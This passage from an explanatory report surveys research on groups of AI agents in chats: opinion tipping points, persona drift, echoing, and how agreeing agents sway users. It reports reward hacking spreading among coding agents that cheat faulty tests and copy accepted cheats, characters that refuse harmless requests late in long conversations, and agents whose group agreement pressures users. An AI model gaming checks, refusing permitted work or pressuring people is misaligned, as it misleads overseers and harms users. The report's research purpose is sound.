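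By this measure, groups of Gemma 3 27B could stay stuck on the unfavoured side for more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with about 60% for Gemini and 30% for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues checked the boundary on 20 random pairs for each model by starting groups with 95% of agents on the unfavoured side. The boundary separated the groups that stayed there from those that returned. Gemma groups that began evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always ended on the first, but nearly all stayed on the second when 90% of agents began there. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, Gemma groups ended on renewable energy from every starting point.

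The paper calls the stuck states "misaligned", meaning only that a group has settled against its members' leaning. The term sounds more alarming than it should, since the pairs include harmless choices such as pizza and pasta. The percentages also depend on the prompt, because changing its wording moved some pairs across the boundary.

### Tipping points and group memory

Stubborn agents, which never change their opinion, can sometimes move a group out of a position it is stuck in. De Marzo and colleagues added stubborn agents to a group of 50 ordinary ones and later removed them. On the gender question, 35 stubborn agents moved the group to the opposite opinion, and it kept that opinion after they were removed. On renewable energy, even 225 had no lasting effect.

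The researchers also changed the number of stubborn agents gradually, from 30 on one side to 30 on the other and back again. The group switched opinion at a different point on the way back than on the way out, so with the same number of stubborn agents it could hold either opinion, depending on its history. Physicists call this hysteresis. The agents had no memory between steps, so the group's past affected them only through the list of opinions that each agent read.

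The equations predicted the observed tipping points well. In the example with β = 2 and h = 0.1, they imply that about 15 stubborn agents would push a group of 50 off its favoured opinion, and about six would bring it back, because the other agents already lean that way. For some real opinion pairs, stubborn agents numbering less than a tenth of the group were enough to tip it.

Removing a character from a group chat might undo even less, because its old messages usually stay in the transcript, whereas the stubborn agents disappeared from the list when they left. A character that talks a lot could also have the effect of several stubborn agents.

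Stuck states last a long time but not forever, because a run of chance changes can eventually carry any finite group past the tipping point. In *Metastability for the dilute Curie-Weiss model with Glauber dynamics*, Bovier, Marello and Pulvirenti (2019) analysed the average time this takes in large magnetic systems with some links missing at random.

### Small groups and real arguments

The equations describe large groups whose members have no memory and exchange no arguments. De Marzo's agents did not see their own previous opinion. A chat may have three to five characters, and chance matters much more in such a small group.

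Suppose four characters have β = 2 and h = 0.1, and all of them hold the opposite of the opinion they lean toward. If one switches by chance, each of the other three sees one character with the favored opinion and two without it, and its probability of switching rises from 0.03 to 0.28. If a second switches, the probability for the remaining two rises to 0.85. In a group of 50, the first switch raises each remaining character's probability only from 0.027 to 0.031. A small cast can therefore escape a stuck state quickly, and can fall into one just as easily. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows whether the same curve holds for so few characters.

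The evidence on how β changes with group size is also inconsistent. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) used an earlier version of the equation without h and found a weaker pull in larger groups for most models. In the 2026 experiments, the pull stayed the same or rose slightly between 20 and 500 agents. Neither set of measurements included groups of fewer than ten.

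*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence about the role of chance. It simulated a naming game in which random pairs of agents, with a memory of recent rounds, each chose a word and scored points if the words matched. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", 63% of the smallest groups shown settled on "African", compared with all of the largest. Early luck decided the outcome in many of the small groups, while the large ones became predictable. Depending on the model and the words, groups became predictable at sizes ranging from two agents to about 10,000.

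Arguments and personas make the outcome depend even more on the model. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) describes the closest test to a group chat. Ten agents, each with a one-sentence persona, discussed subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds. In each round, they read everyone's previous statements, wrote a new one, and then answered a six-item questionnaire. They could also see their own recent answers.

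Without discussion, agents with strongly committed personas all kept to their side in all five models tested. With discussion, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash agents stayed in two separate camps, and GPT-4.1's supporters of subsidies became more extreme. Positions converged among GPT-5.6 Sol agents and among Claude Opus 5 agents, and 40% of the Claude agents were no longer on their assigned side by the end. The comparison cannot fully isolate the effect of reading other agents' statements, because control agents neither read nor wrote any. Each condition also had only a few runs.

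In *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, Yang (2026) found a similar division in written discussions among six agents. Groups of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 nearly agreed by the end, with spreads of 3.0 and 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 100. Groups of DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.7 Max stayed far apart, with spreads between 59 and 76. Yet when Yang measured how far each model moved towards one peer's number, DeepSeek moved furthest and Claude least. A developer therefore can't estimate how a cast will behave by testing how easily one character sways another.

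Some of the movement in these discussions would happen without any group. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) gave 25 agents personas and had them exchange reasons on contested topics for ten rounds. They used three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and paired each group with a run in which the same agents saw only their own earlier text. In these solo runs, the variance in the agents' opinions fell by 44% on average. The groups ended with less variance than the solo runs in 98 of 108 comparisons, and in 53 group runs every agent that still held a position was on the same side. Three changes to the prompt and procedure, such as hiding names and reminding agents of vanishing arguments, mostly delayed the loss of variance by about one round.

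### Who hears whom

In most of these experiments, every agent could see every other, as characters can when they share a transcript. Some programs restrict this. In the first version of Character.AI's Character Group Chat, a character could react only to the latest message, so influence had to pass from one message to the next.

Restricting which agents can read one another slows agreement in models that tend to agree. When Yang arranged six agents in a ring, so that each read only its two neighbours, Claude and GPT-5.5 groups finished with spreads of about 35 rather than under 5. The other three models stayed divided with or without this restriction.

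Groups that agree faster can be more accurate on average and still make more high-confidence errors. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2026), seven agents judged 448 claims already rated by a fact-checking website. In one setting, GPT-4o groups took 5.1 rounds to agree when each agent had two neighbours and 3.4 when all were connected, and accuracy rose from 79% to 85%. However, more links also produced more wrong answers held with high confidence. A fixed formula combined the agents' judgments in each round, so the language models did not control how much weight their neighbours' judgments received.

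Han and colleagues also tested groups in which one central agent collected the others' answers and decided. With GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 in the same group, accuracy was 82% when GPT-4o had the central role and 77% when GPT-3.5 did. If one character in a chat sums up for the rest, that character's model probably matters most.

It also takes fewer committed agents to tip a group when those agents are well connected. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated the naming game with 1,000 to 100,000 agents, using choice probabilities taken from four language models. They measured how many committed agents it took to overturn an established word in groups of 10,000. On a network with a few very well-connected members, the median share needed was 3% of the group when the committed agents held the best-connected positions,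 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they had the fewest links. For most models, tests in which any agent could meet any other overstated how hard a group was to tip.

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) appears to contradict this. Dhayalkar measured how eight small open models revised their confidence in a claim after hearing from a peer, then used the results to simulate 10,000 agents. How connected the network was explained almost none of the variation in groups' final positions. The model's own drift and the wording of messages mattered far more, and groups of four models became confident in false claims whatever the network looked like.

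The two studies measured different outcomes, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. Passaro and colleagues also found that the network rarely changed which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. The model usually determines which position wins, while the shape of the network mainly affects how quickly the group settles and how many insistent members it would take to overturn the result.

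The effect of a network's structure can depend on how much the agents remember. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran 16 agents on eight networks, with each agent linked to three others. With longer memories, groups settled more slowly in decentralized networks and faster in centralized or clustered ones, but the faster groups split into factions that used different words. A large cast spread over several rooms might resemble one of these networks, but characters that share a full transcript do not.

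### Cheating that spreads between task agents

In De Marzo's equation, one dissenter among 50 has almost no effect, but a behaviour can spread from a single example if others find it useful. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that this can happen quickly among agents that write code. Reward hacking means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told agents to report any task they could not complete. The 17 preregistered experiments covered 20,111 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna.

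When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. But 33% of team members cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had no example to follow. Vaid traced this to the statement in the instructions that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

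Seeing one accepted cheat in the record made most models more likely to cheat. With such an example, 96% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated, compared with 44% without one. The corresponding shares were 86% and 9% for GPT-4.1, and 58% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated as well. A warning in the team chat worked much better if it came before the system had accepted anything. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, while 82% copied one labelled as accepted.

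Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Every agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in clustered ones, though the experiment was too small to establish a difference. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

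The effect could persist after the example was gone, as it did in De Marzo's groups. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty. The rate was 32% for agents that had not seen one and 39% when a fresh agent took over with only written notes, so most of the effect depended on keeping the conversation in the context.

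These results are only indirect evidence about characters. The agents had no personas, and every task was a programming problem. They could also learn from a teammate's cheat how to pass a test that honest work could not pass, which may explain why so many copied it even after a rejection. A character that insults the user or breaks a platform's rules usually gives the others no such advantage. But its message stays in the transcript, and if nobody corrects it, the other characters may respond much as Vaid's agents did to an accepted submission.

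## How characters lose their identity in long conversations

A persona has a fixed length, so its share of the context shrinks as a chat goes on. Suppose Tobias's persona is 100 words long and each message is about 40. After five messages, the persona makes up a third of what the model reads before it writes as Tobias, but after 100 messages it makes up about 2%. And if Dana, Ines and Tobias write equally often, two-thirds of the transcript is in the other two characters' voices.

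A language model uses a process called attention to give some parts of its context more weight than others as it picks each word. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found drift within eight rounds of conversation and suggested that a persona receives less attention as the transcript grows. Training may make drift worse, because it rewards agreeable replies and a persona may call for a rude or distracted one.

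A character can fade even while its full description is still in the model's context window. In *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025), seven models played fictional characters for more than 100 rounds, and the characters faded even though the longest conversations stayed well within each model's context limit.

### What a model falls back to

When a persona fades, the model still has to write in some voice. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Claude's developer, Anthropic, propose an explanation for that voice. During pre-training, a model learns to continue all kinds of text, which requires it to imitate many real people and fictional characters. Developers then train it further on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant". In their account, this second stage selects and refines one character that the model could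 already write, and people who use an AI assistant are mostly talking to that character.

A character whose persona weakens would probably start to sound like the Assistant, because the Assistant is the role the model has been trained most to play. This is a plausible inference from the account by Marks and colleagues, who do not discuss casts of characters.

After researchers trained models to write insecure code, the models expressed a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations, but not when the training prompts had explicitly asked for insecure code. Both results make sense if a model learns what sort of character would give such replies. Other researchers found internal patterns that are active when a model reads text involving sarcastic people, and strengthening those patterns made the Assistant sarcastic too.

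The idea that the Assistant's character explains most of what an AI system does is an interpretation of these findings, and a much broader claim. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is. It is also hard to disprove, because it can treat odd behaviour as a poor portrayal of the Assistant. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that 3 + 5 = 8 and then answered that this was incorrect, and Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray the Assistant and failed.

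Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default character in models' internal activity. (Jack Lindsey is an author of both works, so they are not fully independent.) They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and again without a role. They averaged the activity for each role and then calculated a direction:

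v = a_Assistant − a_roles

Here a_Assistant is the model's average activity when it answers as itself, and a_roles is its average activity over all the roles. How far a reply lies along v indicates how Assistant-like the model is at that moment. The consultant and reviewer roles lie near the Assistant end, and the ghost and bard roles lie near the other.

Pushing a model along this direction changed what it wrote, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen it was an economist and asked where it came from, it named its developer. After they pushed it away from the Assistant end, it said it was born in São Paulo. They acknowledge that a single straight direction probably misses part of what makes up the Assistant, and none of the three models was among the most capable available.

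The researchers then tracked the models, with no persona assigned, through conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users. The models stayed near the Assistant end when the user wanted help with code or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved from the previous reply. A model's position therefore seems to depend mostly on what the user has just asked.

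Practical questions can also pull a model out of a role. In one case, Qwen began answering unethical questions after being prompted to act as a broker of insider information. The user then asked for a series of ordinary explanations, and Qwen's activity returned to the Assistant's usual range. When the user next asked about a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the runs. Similarly, Tobias might sound less like himself after Dana asks for a checklist for reviewing a lease. But in a group chat, the latest message often comes from another character, and nobody has measured how that affects a model's position.

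### Echoing

A character can also slip into the role of the one it is talking to. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, studied this in conversations between a customer agent and a seller agent. They ran more than 2,500 conversations across 66 pairings of 22 customer configurations with three sellers. The agents negotiated over cars, hotel rooms or industrial supplies, and in a fourth domain a patient agent consulted a doctor agent. Neither agent could see the other's instructions or goals.

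In one hotel booking, the customer agent began to write like hotel staff and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted. GPT-4o read every completed conversation and flagged cases like this. It agreed with human raters on 91% of a sample of 150 conversations.

| Customer model | Conversations with echoing in the three sales domains |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73%, depending on the domain |
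| GPT-4o | 17–58%, depending on the domain |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13%, depending on the domain |
| GPT-5 | 2–10%, depending on the domain |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% on average |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1% on average |

Most models echoed less often in the medical consultations, possibly because a doctor and a patient have more clearly separate roles. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception and echoed in 30% of the consultations.

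Reasoning before each reply made little difference. Reasoning models echoed in 32.8% of conversations and non-reasoning models in 37.7%, and the rate was almost the same at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Stronger instructions did not solve the problem either. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in at least 64% of conversations even when its prompt stated that it was not responsible for the hotel's success.

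Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, in conversations that lasted an average of 9.6 turns, so it usually appeared as the two sides were closing a deal. Shekkizhar and colleagues take the timing as a sign that longer conversations weaken an agent's role, but it could reflect the stage of the negotiation as much as the length of the conversation. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 seldom echoed, but when they did, it was around turns 3 and 4.

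Customer agents echoed their partners more than seller agents did. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that training data may favour the business side of such conversations. A hotel clerk is also much more like a helpful Assistant than a guest is, so some of what looks like mirroring could be a return to the default character. The experiment cannot separate the two. Researchers could test this by pairing a character with a partner who is nothing like the Assistant, such as a pirate.

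None of this showed up in the task completion rate, the usual measure of success, which was 93% across all conversations. A group chat can likewise seem to run smoothly after one of its characters has lost its identity.

Two changes to the format of a conversation worked better than instructions. In the first, Shekkizhar and colleagues required every reply to start with a short description of the agent's own role, followed by the message, and passed only the message to the other agent. This cut echoing to 9%, but the test covered only GPT and Claude Sonnet models. It left out the Gemini models, one of which had the highest rate, so the 9% is not directly comparable with the averages above.

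The second change is to give each agent its own copy of the transcript, which labels that agent's lines as its own and the rest as its partner's. In ordinary chat formats, the same label can mean "me" to one agent and "the other one" to its partner. Luo and Laban (2026) tested the change in *SPASM* with all nine pairings of GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus. Depending on the pairing, human raters found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations with the ordinary format and in none with the new one.

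The raters found no echoing in the new format, but this result deserves some caution. An automatic judge flagged 3% to 24% of those conversations, and the raters disagreed every time, although they usually found more echoing than the judge did in the ordinary format. Even so, the size of the drop suggests that much of the echoing came from confusion about who was speaking.

That confusion could be worse with more characters. According to Marks and colleagues, nearly all the dialogues that developers use in the later stage of training have one user and one Assistant, so the format has no natural place for a third speaker. Luo and Laban's method could give each partner a separate label, but they tested it with only two agents.

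### Where conversations settle

Even when two agents keep their roles distinct, their conversation may drift into a characteristic tone or style, known as an attractor state. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites a 2025 report from Anthropic that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, more than 90% of conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy slightly amplifies the other's positive tone, but nobody has established the cause.

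Ko and Geiping looked for less dramatic patterns in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, using seven models that included Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 and GPT-4o mini. One agent argued for a position and the other against it, using either the same model or different ones. The researchers converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning and style, then subtracted the topic's average so that they could compare debates on different subjects.

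When a model debated itself, its conversations ended up similar to one another and distinct from those of other models, regardless of topic. Claude Haiku talked a lot about the conversation itself, Grok kept rebutting, and Nvidia's Nemotron agreed forcefully. Each model's conversations remained distinct when the agents had no side to defend, so the debate format did not cause the differences.

Mixing models brought these styles closer together without merging them. Ko and Geiping measured this with a contraction score:

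C = 1 − d_mixed / d_self

Here d_self is the distance between the points where two models end up when each debates itself, and d_mixed is the distance when they debate each other. If two models end up 10 units apart when each debates itself and 7.6 apart when they debate each other, C is 24%. C averaged 23.6% over 17 pairings and reached 68% for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano. Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up slightly further apart after debating each other than after debating themselves.

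The influence was often one-sided. Claude Haiku moved an average of 27% of the way towards its partners' usual endpoints, while its partners began to comment more on the conversation. GPT-4.1 nano moved 67% of the way, but only one reported pairing included that model. Replies in mixed debates also shifted in directions that were typical of neither model.

Models that grew similar in style did not always grow similar in opinion. In mixed debates, Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift towards neutral positions whether they started for or against, while Grok stayed firmly supportive even when its style came close to its opponent's.

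These agents had a side to argue but no personality, so the results describe the default behavior that may remain if a character's persona fades. If several characters run on one model, they will probably start to sound alike as their personas fade. Characters on different models should remain easier to tell apart, but one model's habits may spread to the rest.

The partner's model can also affect how recognizable a persona is. Luo and Laban took everything a persona's agent had written in a conversation and looked for the most similar conversation in their data. When GPT-4o-mini played the persona, the closest match had the same persona 96% of the time if the partner was also GPT-4o-mini, but 50% if it was DeepSeek-V3.2. Personas played by DeepSeek or Qwen stayed above 90% with every partner, so this weakness may be specific to GPT-4o-mini.

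### Measuring drift

To measure drift, a developer can ask a character the same questions before the conversation and at intervals during it, then compare the answers. The questions and answers should stay out of the transcript, because they would otherwise remind the character of its persona. Luo and Laban asked about a character's concerns, emotions and motivations, and used this formula:

drift at turn t = 1 − cos(E(A_0), E(A_t))

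A_0 is the answer before the conversation and A_t is the answer at turn t. E is an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction, which gives a drift of 0.

Suppose a developer keeps asking Tobias what worries him most about moving house. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for this example. If each embedding is a vector of length 1, the cosine between two embeddings is the sum of the products of their matching numbers.

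| When | Tobias's answer | Embedding | Cosine with first answer | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | "Signing something I haven't read." | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Turn 10 | "Missing a clause in the small print." | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Turn 20 | "Losing a good flat by waiting." | (1.0, 0.0) | 0.60 | 0.40 |

By turn 20, Tobias sounds like Ines. The score does not show whether he has lost his persona or has learned something that would change a careful person's mind. To find out, a developer has to read the answers or compare them with those of a character who saw the same facts but not Ines's opinions.

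Asking a character about its persona can also fail to reveal drift. Leins and colleagues cite earlier work in which models still gave answers that fitted their persona when researchers asked about it, but showed the persona less and less in open conversation. Tobias might still describe himself as cautious after he has stopped giving cautious advice, so a good test would also rate his ordinary messages.

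Marking each agent's own lines reduced drift by only 0.006 to 0.042 on Luo and Laban's measure, and the smallest reduction could have been due to chance. Human raters found that the same change removed echoing entirely. A character can therefore keep track of which speaker it is and still change gradually.

### When a fading character becomes more cautious

Drift can make a character safer when the character falls back to a cautious Assistant. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested eight characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, on Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron. In some conversations the user interviewed the character about itself, and in others the user asked for practical help, such as a recipe or a travel plan. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points and added test questions there to compare the same character early and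 late.

Characters lost their identity in both kinds of conversation, and lost it faster when the user wanted practical help. Lu and colleagues' results would predict this, since practical requests kept their models near the Assistant persona. The characters' answers to a personality test moved towards those that the same model gave without a persona, and the number of word patterns that set the characters apart from the default fell by 41%. Characters played by larger models also lost their identity, but to a lesser degree.

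At the start of a conversation, models playing a character were more likely than the default to comply with harmful requests. As the conversation went on, they refused more of them and came close to the default refusal rate. Luz de Araujo and colleagues report that Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, answered a question about killing someone painfully at the start but refused it after 102 rounds.

Characters in the interview-style conversations also refused harmless requests more often as the conversations went on. After 102 rounds, Gemma 3 27B, playing a witch, refused to explain how to stage a massacre for a television show. A return to the default does not obviously explain this increase, because models in character had refused more harmless requests than the default from the beginning.

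A character that drifts toward the model's default behaviour does not always become safer. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) gave DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash either a sarcastic persona, a cold one or none. They replayed 100 scripts of 100 user messages with each and had a language model rate the 90,000 replies. Over a conversation, the sarcastic characters' ratings for inappropriate communication fell by about three points on a seven-point scale for DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, but hardly at all for Gemini. The cold characters, whose prompt told them to avoid empathy, grew warmer and more human-like on all three models. Someone who wants an impersonal source of medical information may therefore end up with a sympathetic one, and may trust it more than they should.

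This can be consistent with Lu and colleagues' finding that models move away from the Assistant in emotional conversations, because Reani and colleagues compared each character with the same model's default replies to the same messages. A character and the default can grow more alike while both become warmer. Lu and colleagues also describe default models that ended up encouraging a distressed simulated user to withdraw from other people, a risk that matters particularly on companion platforms.

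### What reminders achieve

The simplest remedy is to remind the model of the persona during the conversation. Leins and colleagues tested this in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, using GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who told a friend about the school day. After every four turns, four models rated how strongly the student showed 18 symptoms, giving a total score from 0 to 54. The first scores averaged 26 to 28 in every group.

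| What the program inserted | Reduction in the rate of decline | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 7.6 |
| A two-sentence reminder | 22–27% | 10.6–10.9 |
| The whole persona again | 35–38% | 12.9–13.2 |
| An instruction about specific behaviour | 87% | 18.9 |

The reductions cover only the period after the reminders began, and the scores had already dropped by then. No method stopped the decline. For the persona with milder symptoms, the two-sentence reminder had no clear effect.

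In the most successful method, a separate model compared the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start, then wrote a short instruction, for example to show more of a symptom that had faded. This model used ratings from the same four judges that determined the final score, so part of the 87% may come from instructions that fitted the rating scale well. Reminding a character only after it had drifted worked no better overall than reminding it on a fixed schedule.

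Reminders had only a brief effect because each one applied to a single reply and then disappeared. When reminders followed a fixed schedule, scores held roughly steady over intervals with a reminder and fell by about five points over intervals without one. More frequent reminders might help, but Shekkizhar and colleagues found that refreshing their agents' identities during a negotiation disrupted the flow of the conversation.

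In Leins and colleagues' experiment, the student's friend never saw the reminders. A group chat likewise needs to hide each character's reminders from the others, or a correction meant for Ines would also influence Tobias.

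## How agreement among several characters moves a user

Suppose Dana asks whether her lease lets the landlord raise the rent before June, and Ines, Tobias and a third character, Mara, all answer no. Assume each gets 70% of such yes-or-no questions right. If they answer independently, all three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³) and all three are wrong 2.7% of the time (0.3³). They therefore agree on 37% of questions, and when they agree, they are right about 93% of the time (34.3 / 37). If all three repeat one model's answer, they always agree but are right only 70% of the time.

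A simple model covers the cases in between. With probability c, all three voices repeat a single answer, and otherwise they answer independently. The correlation between the errors of any two voices is then c, and the chance that a unanimous answer is right is:

P(right, if all agree) = [0.7c + 0.343(1 − c)] / [c + 0.37(1 − c)]

| Relation between the three voices | How often they agree | How often they are right when they agree |
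|---|---|---|
| Independent (c = 0) | 37% | 93% |
| Correlated at 0.391, the average Kohli measured across nine models | 62% | 78% |
| One source (c = 1) | 100% | 70% |

Dana would read the same three messages in every case. Over many questions, how often the characters disagree could give her some evidence of whether they are independent, since independent advisers of this quality would split on 63% of questions. But few users ask that many factual questions, and a developer can write characters who disagree on minor points while sharing every important error.

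A second and third voice from the same source should therefore carry almost no weight with Dana. In experiments, they sometimes do.

### More voices with the same arguments

Song and colleagues tested whether extra agents have an effect when they bring no new arguments. They had 94 people discuss two questions online: whether to allow self-driving cars on roads, and whether violent video games promote violence in young people. Each participant talked to one, three or five agents and knew they were AI. A single agent presented all the scripted arguments in order, while several agents took turns presenting them. GPT-4 wrote only the agents' short reactions to what the participant said. The agents took the participant's side on one question and the opposite side on the other.

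When agents disagreed with participants, those who faced three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while those who faced one agent moved 0.16 points away from the agent's view. Five agents did not shift opinions significantly more than one. In separate analyses of each topic, three agents had a larger effect than one on opinions about video games but not about self-driving cars.

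| Measure | One agent | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who reported some change of opinion when the agents disagreed | 18% | 29% | 37% |
| Participants who reported pressure to agree | 3% | 12% | 20% |
| Average move towards an extreme when the agents agreed with the participant | 0.25 points | 0.13 points | 0.58 points |

When the agents shared the participant's view, five agents made that view significantly more extreme than three did. The effect of a single agent did not differ clearly from that of three or five, so polarisation did not simply increase with the number of agents.

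Participants also rated how much pressure they felt to agree and how much they had relied on the agents' opinions. They felt more pressure with five agents than with one, whether the agents agreed or disagreed with them. With three agents, they felt more pressure only when the agents disagreed with them. One participant compared the agents to a high school clique. The number of agents did not affect how much participants said they relied on the agents' opinions. These self-reports suggest that the additional agents influenced participants through pressure to conform (normative influence) rather than by serving as evidence of what was right (informational influence).

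However, members of the larger groups sometimes praised one another's arguments, and a host agent pointed out that they all agreed. Two participants who said they had felt like outsiders described this kind of remark. A single agent has nobody to endorse it, so the experiment shows the effect of agents that behave as a group. Some of that effect may disappear if the agents simply speak in turn.

Song and colleagues suggest that five opposing agents felt coercive and that participants pushed back, a response psychologists call reactance. They did not measure reactance, and with about 30 people in each group, they could easily have missed a real effect of five agents. In *The More, The Stronger?* (2025), participants discussed two paintings with one or five agents, and five did shift opinions more than one. This may be because people hold looser opinions about a painting they have just seen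 than about violence in video games.

The evidence on age is also patchy. Younger participants changed their opinions more than older ones in the group that talked to three agents about video games, and felt more pressure in the group that talked to five about self-driving cars. Most other comparisons showed no clear relationship. The five-agent group was younger, with an average age of 32 compared with 38 or 39 in the others, so age could partly explain why it felt more pressure. Song and colleagues warn that less educated people may be especially vulnerable to groups of agents, but they found a link between education and felt pressure only among participants who talked to a single agent.

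### Questions of fact and questions of value

The scripted agents argued about social questions with no agreed answer. *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compared such questions with factual ones. Each of the 127 participants, from the United Kingdom and the United States, discussed one value question, such as whether restaurant customers must always leave a tip, and one factual question, such as whether koalas belong to the bear family. Three GPT-4o agents took part in each discussion. Participants rated their opinion from −50 to 50 and their confidence from 0 to 100, at the start and after each of four rounds.

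The program assigned each participant to one of three arrangements. In the first, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In the second, one agent opposed the participant and two agreed. The third began like the second, but one supporter changed sides in round three and the other in round four.

The table shows changes between the start and end of the discussion, calculated from the coefficients of Lee and Lee's statistical model. Distance includes movement in either direction, while net movement is how far people's final opinions had shifted from their first ones toward the agents opposing them.

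| Arrangement | Distance moved, facts | Net movement, facts | Rise in confidence, facts | Distance moved, values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three oppose | 39 points | 16 points | 22 points | 16 points |
| One opposes, two agree | 28 points | 14 points | 14 points | 15 points |
| Opposition spreads from one to three | 24 points | 8 points | 28 points | 15 points |

On questions of value, the arrangement of agents made no difference. People's views moved about 15 points in every group, and only around one in ten people switched sides. On factual questions, three opposing agents moved people's views significantly further than either alternative by the end of the discussion. But much of that movement was not toward the agents' position. Some participants became more certain of their first answer, and most went back and forth.

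Net movement was nearly as large with one opponent as with three, and the differences in this column are not statistically reliable. The differences in how many participants changed sides at some point are not reliable either. The share was 46% when all three agents opposed them, 26% when one did, and 37% when the opposition spread. Small gaps in the table deserve little weight in any case, because similar gaps appeared between groups that had been treated the same. After the first round, before any agent had changed sides, participants in the second and third arrangements had received the same treatment but had moved an estimated 19 and 11 points under the same statistical model.

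A unanimous group unsettled people about koalas but hardly at all about tipping. Lee and Lee suggest this is because people take agreement as a clue to the right answer when there is one, and rely on their own preferences when there isn't. That would be informational influence, which Song and colleagues did not find.

Two features of the design limit this conclusion. Three opposing agents together wrote about three times as many opposing messages as one did, so participants who faced three agents also saw more arguments. The agents also opposed participants' answers whether those were right or wrong. They argued that koalas are bears to people who knew otherwise, and corrected people who thought koalas were bears. Lee and Lee measured how far people moved from their first answer, which does not show whether they ended up better informed.

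### What a dissenting voice does

A study can show whether following a group helps or harms people only if it records how often the group is right. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) did this in *More Isn't Always Better*, with 348 people on a Japanese crowdsourcing platform. Each participant judged 50 cases of one kind: whether an American in the 1990s earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. They answered, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then gave a final answer.

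The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that sort cases through a series of tests, and GPT-4o put each tree's main reasons into sentences. The researchers used only trees that were right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases, so every adviser was 70% accurate, like those in Dana's example. The trees had learned from samples of the same 500 cases, so they were somewhere between independent advisers and copies of one another.

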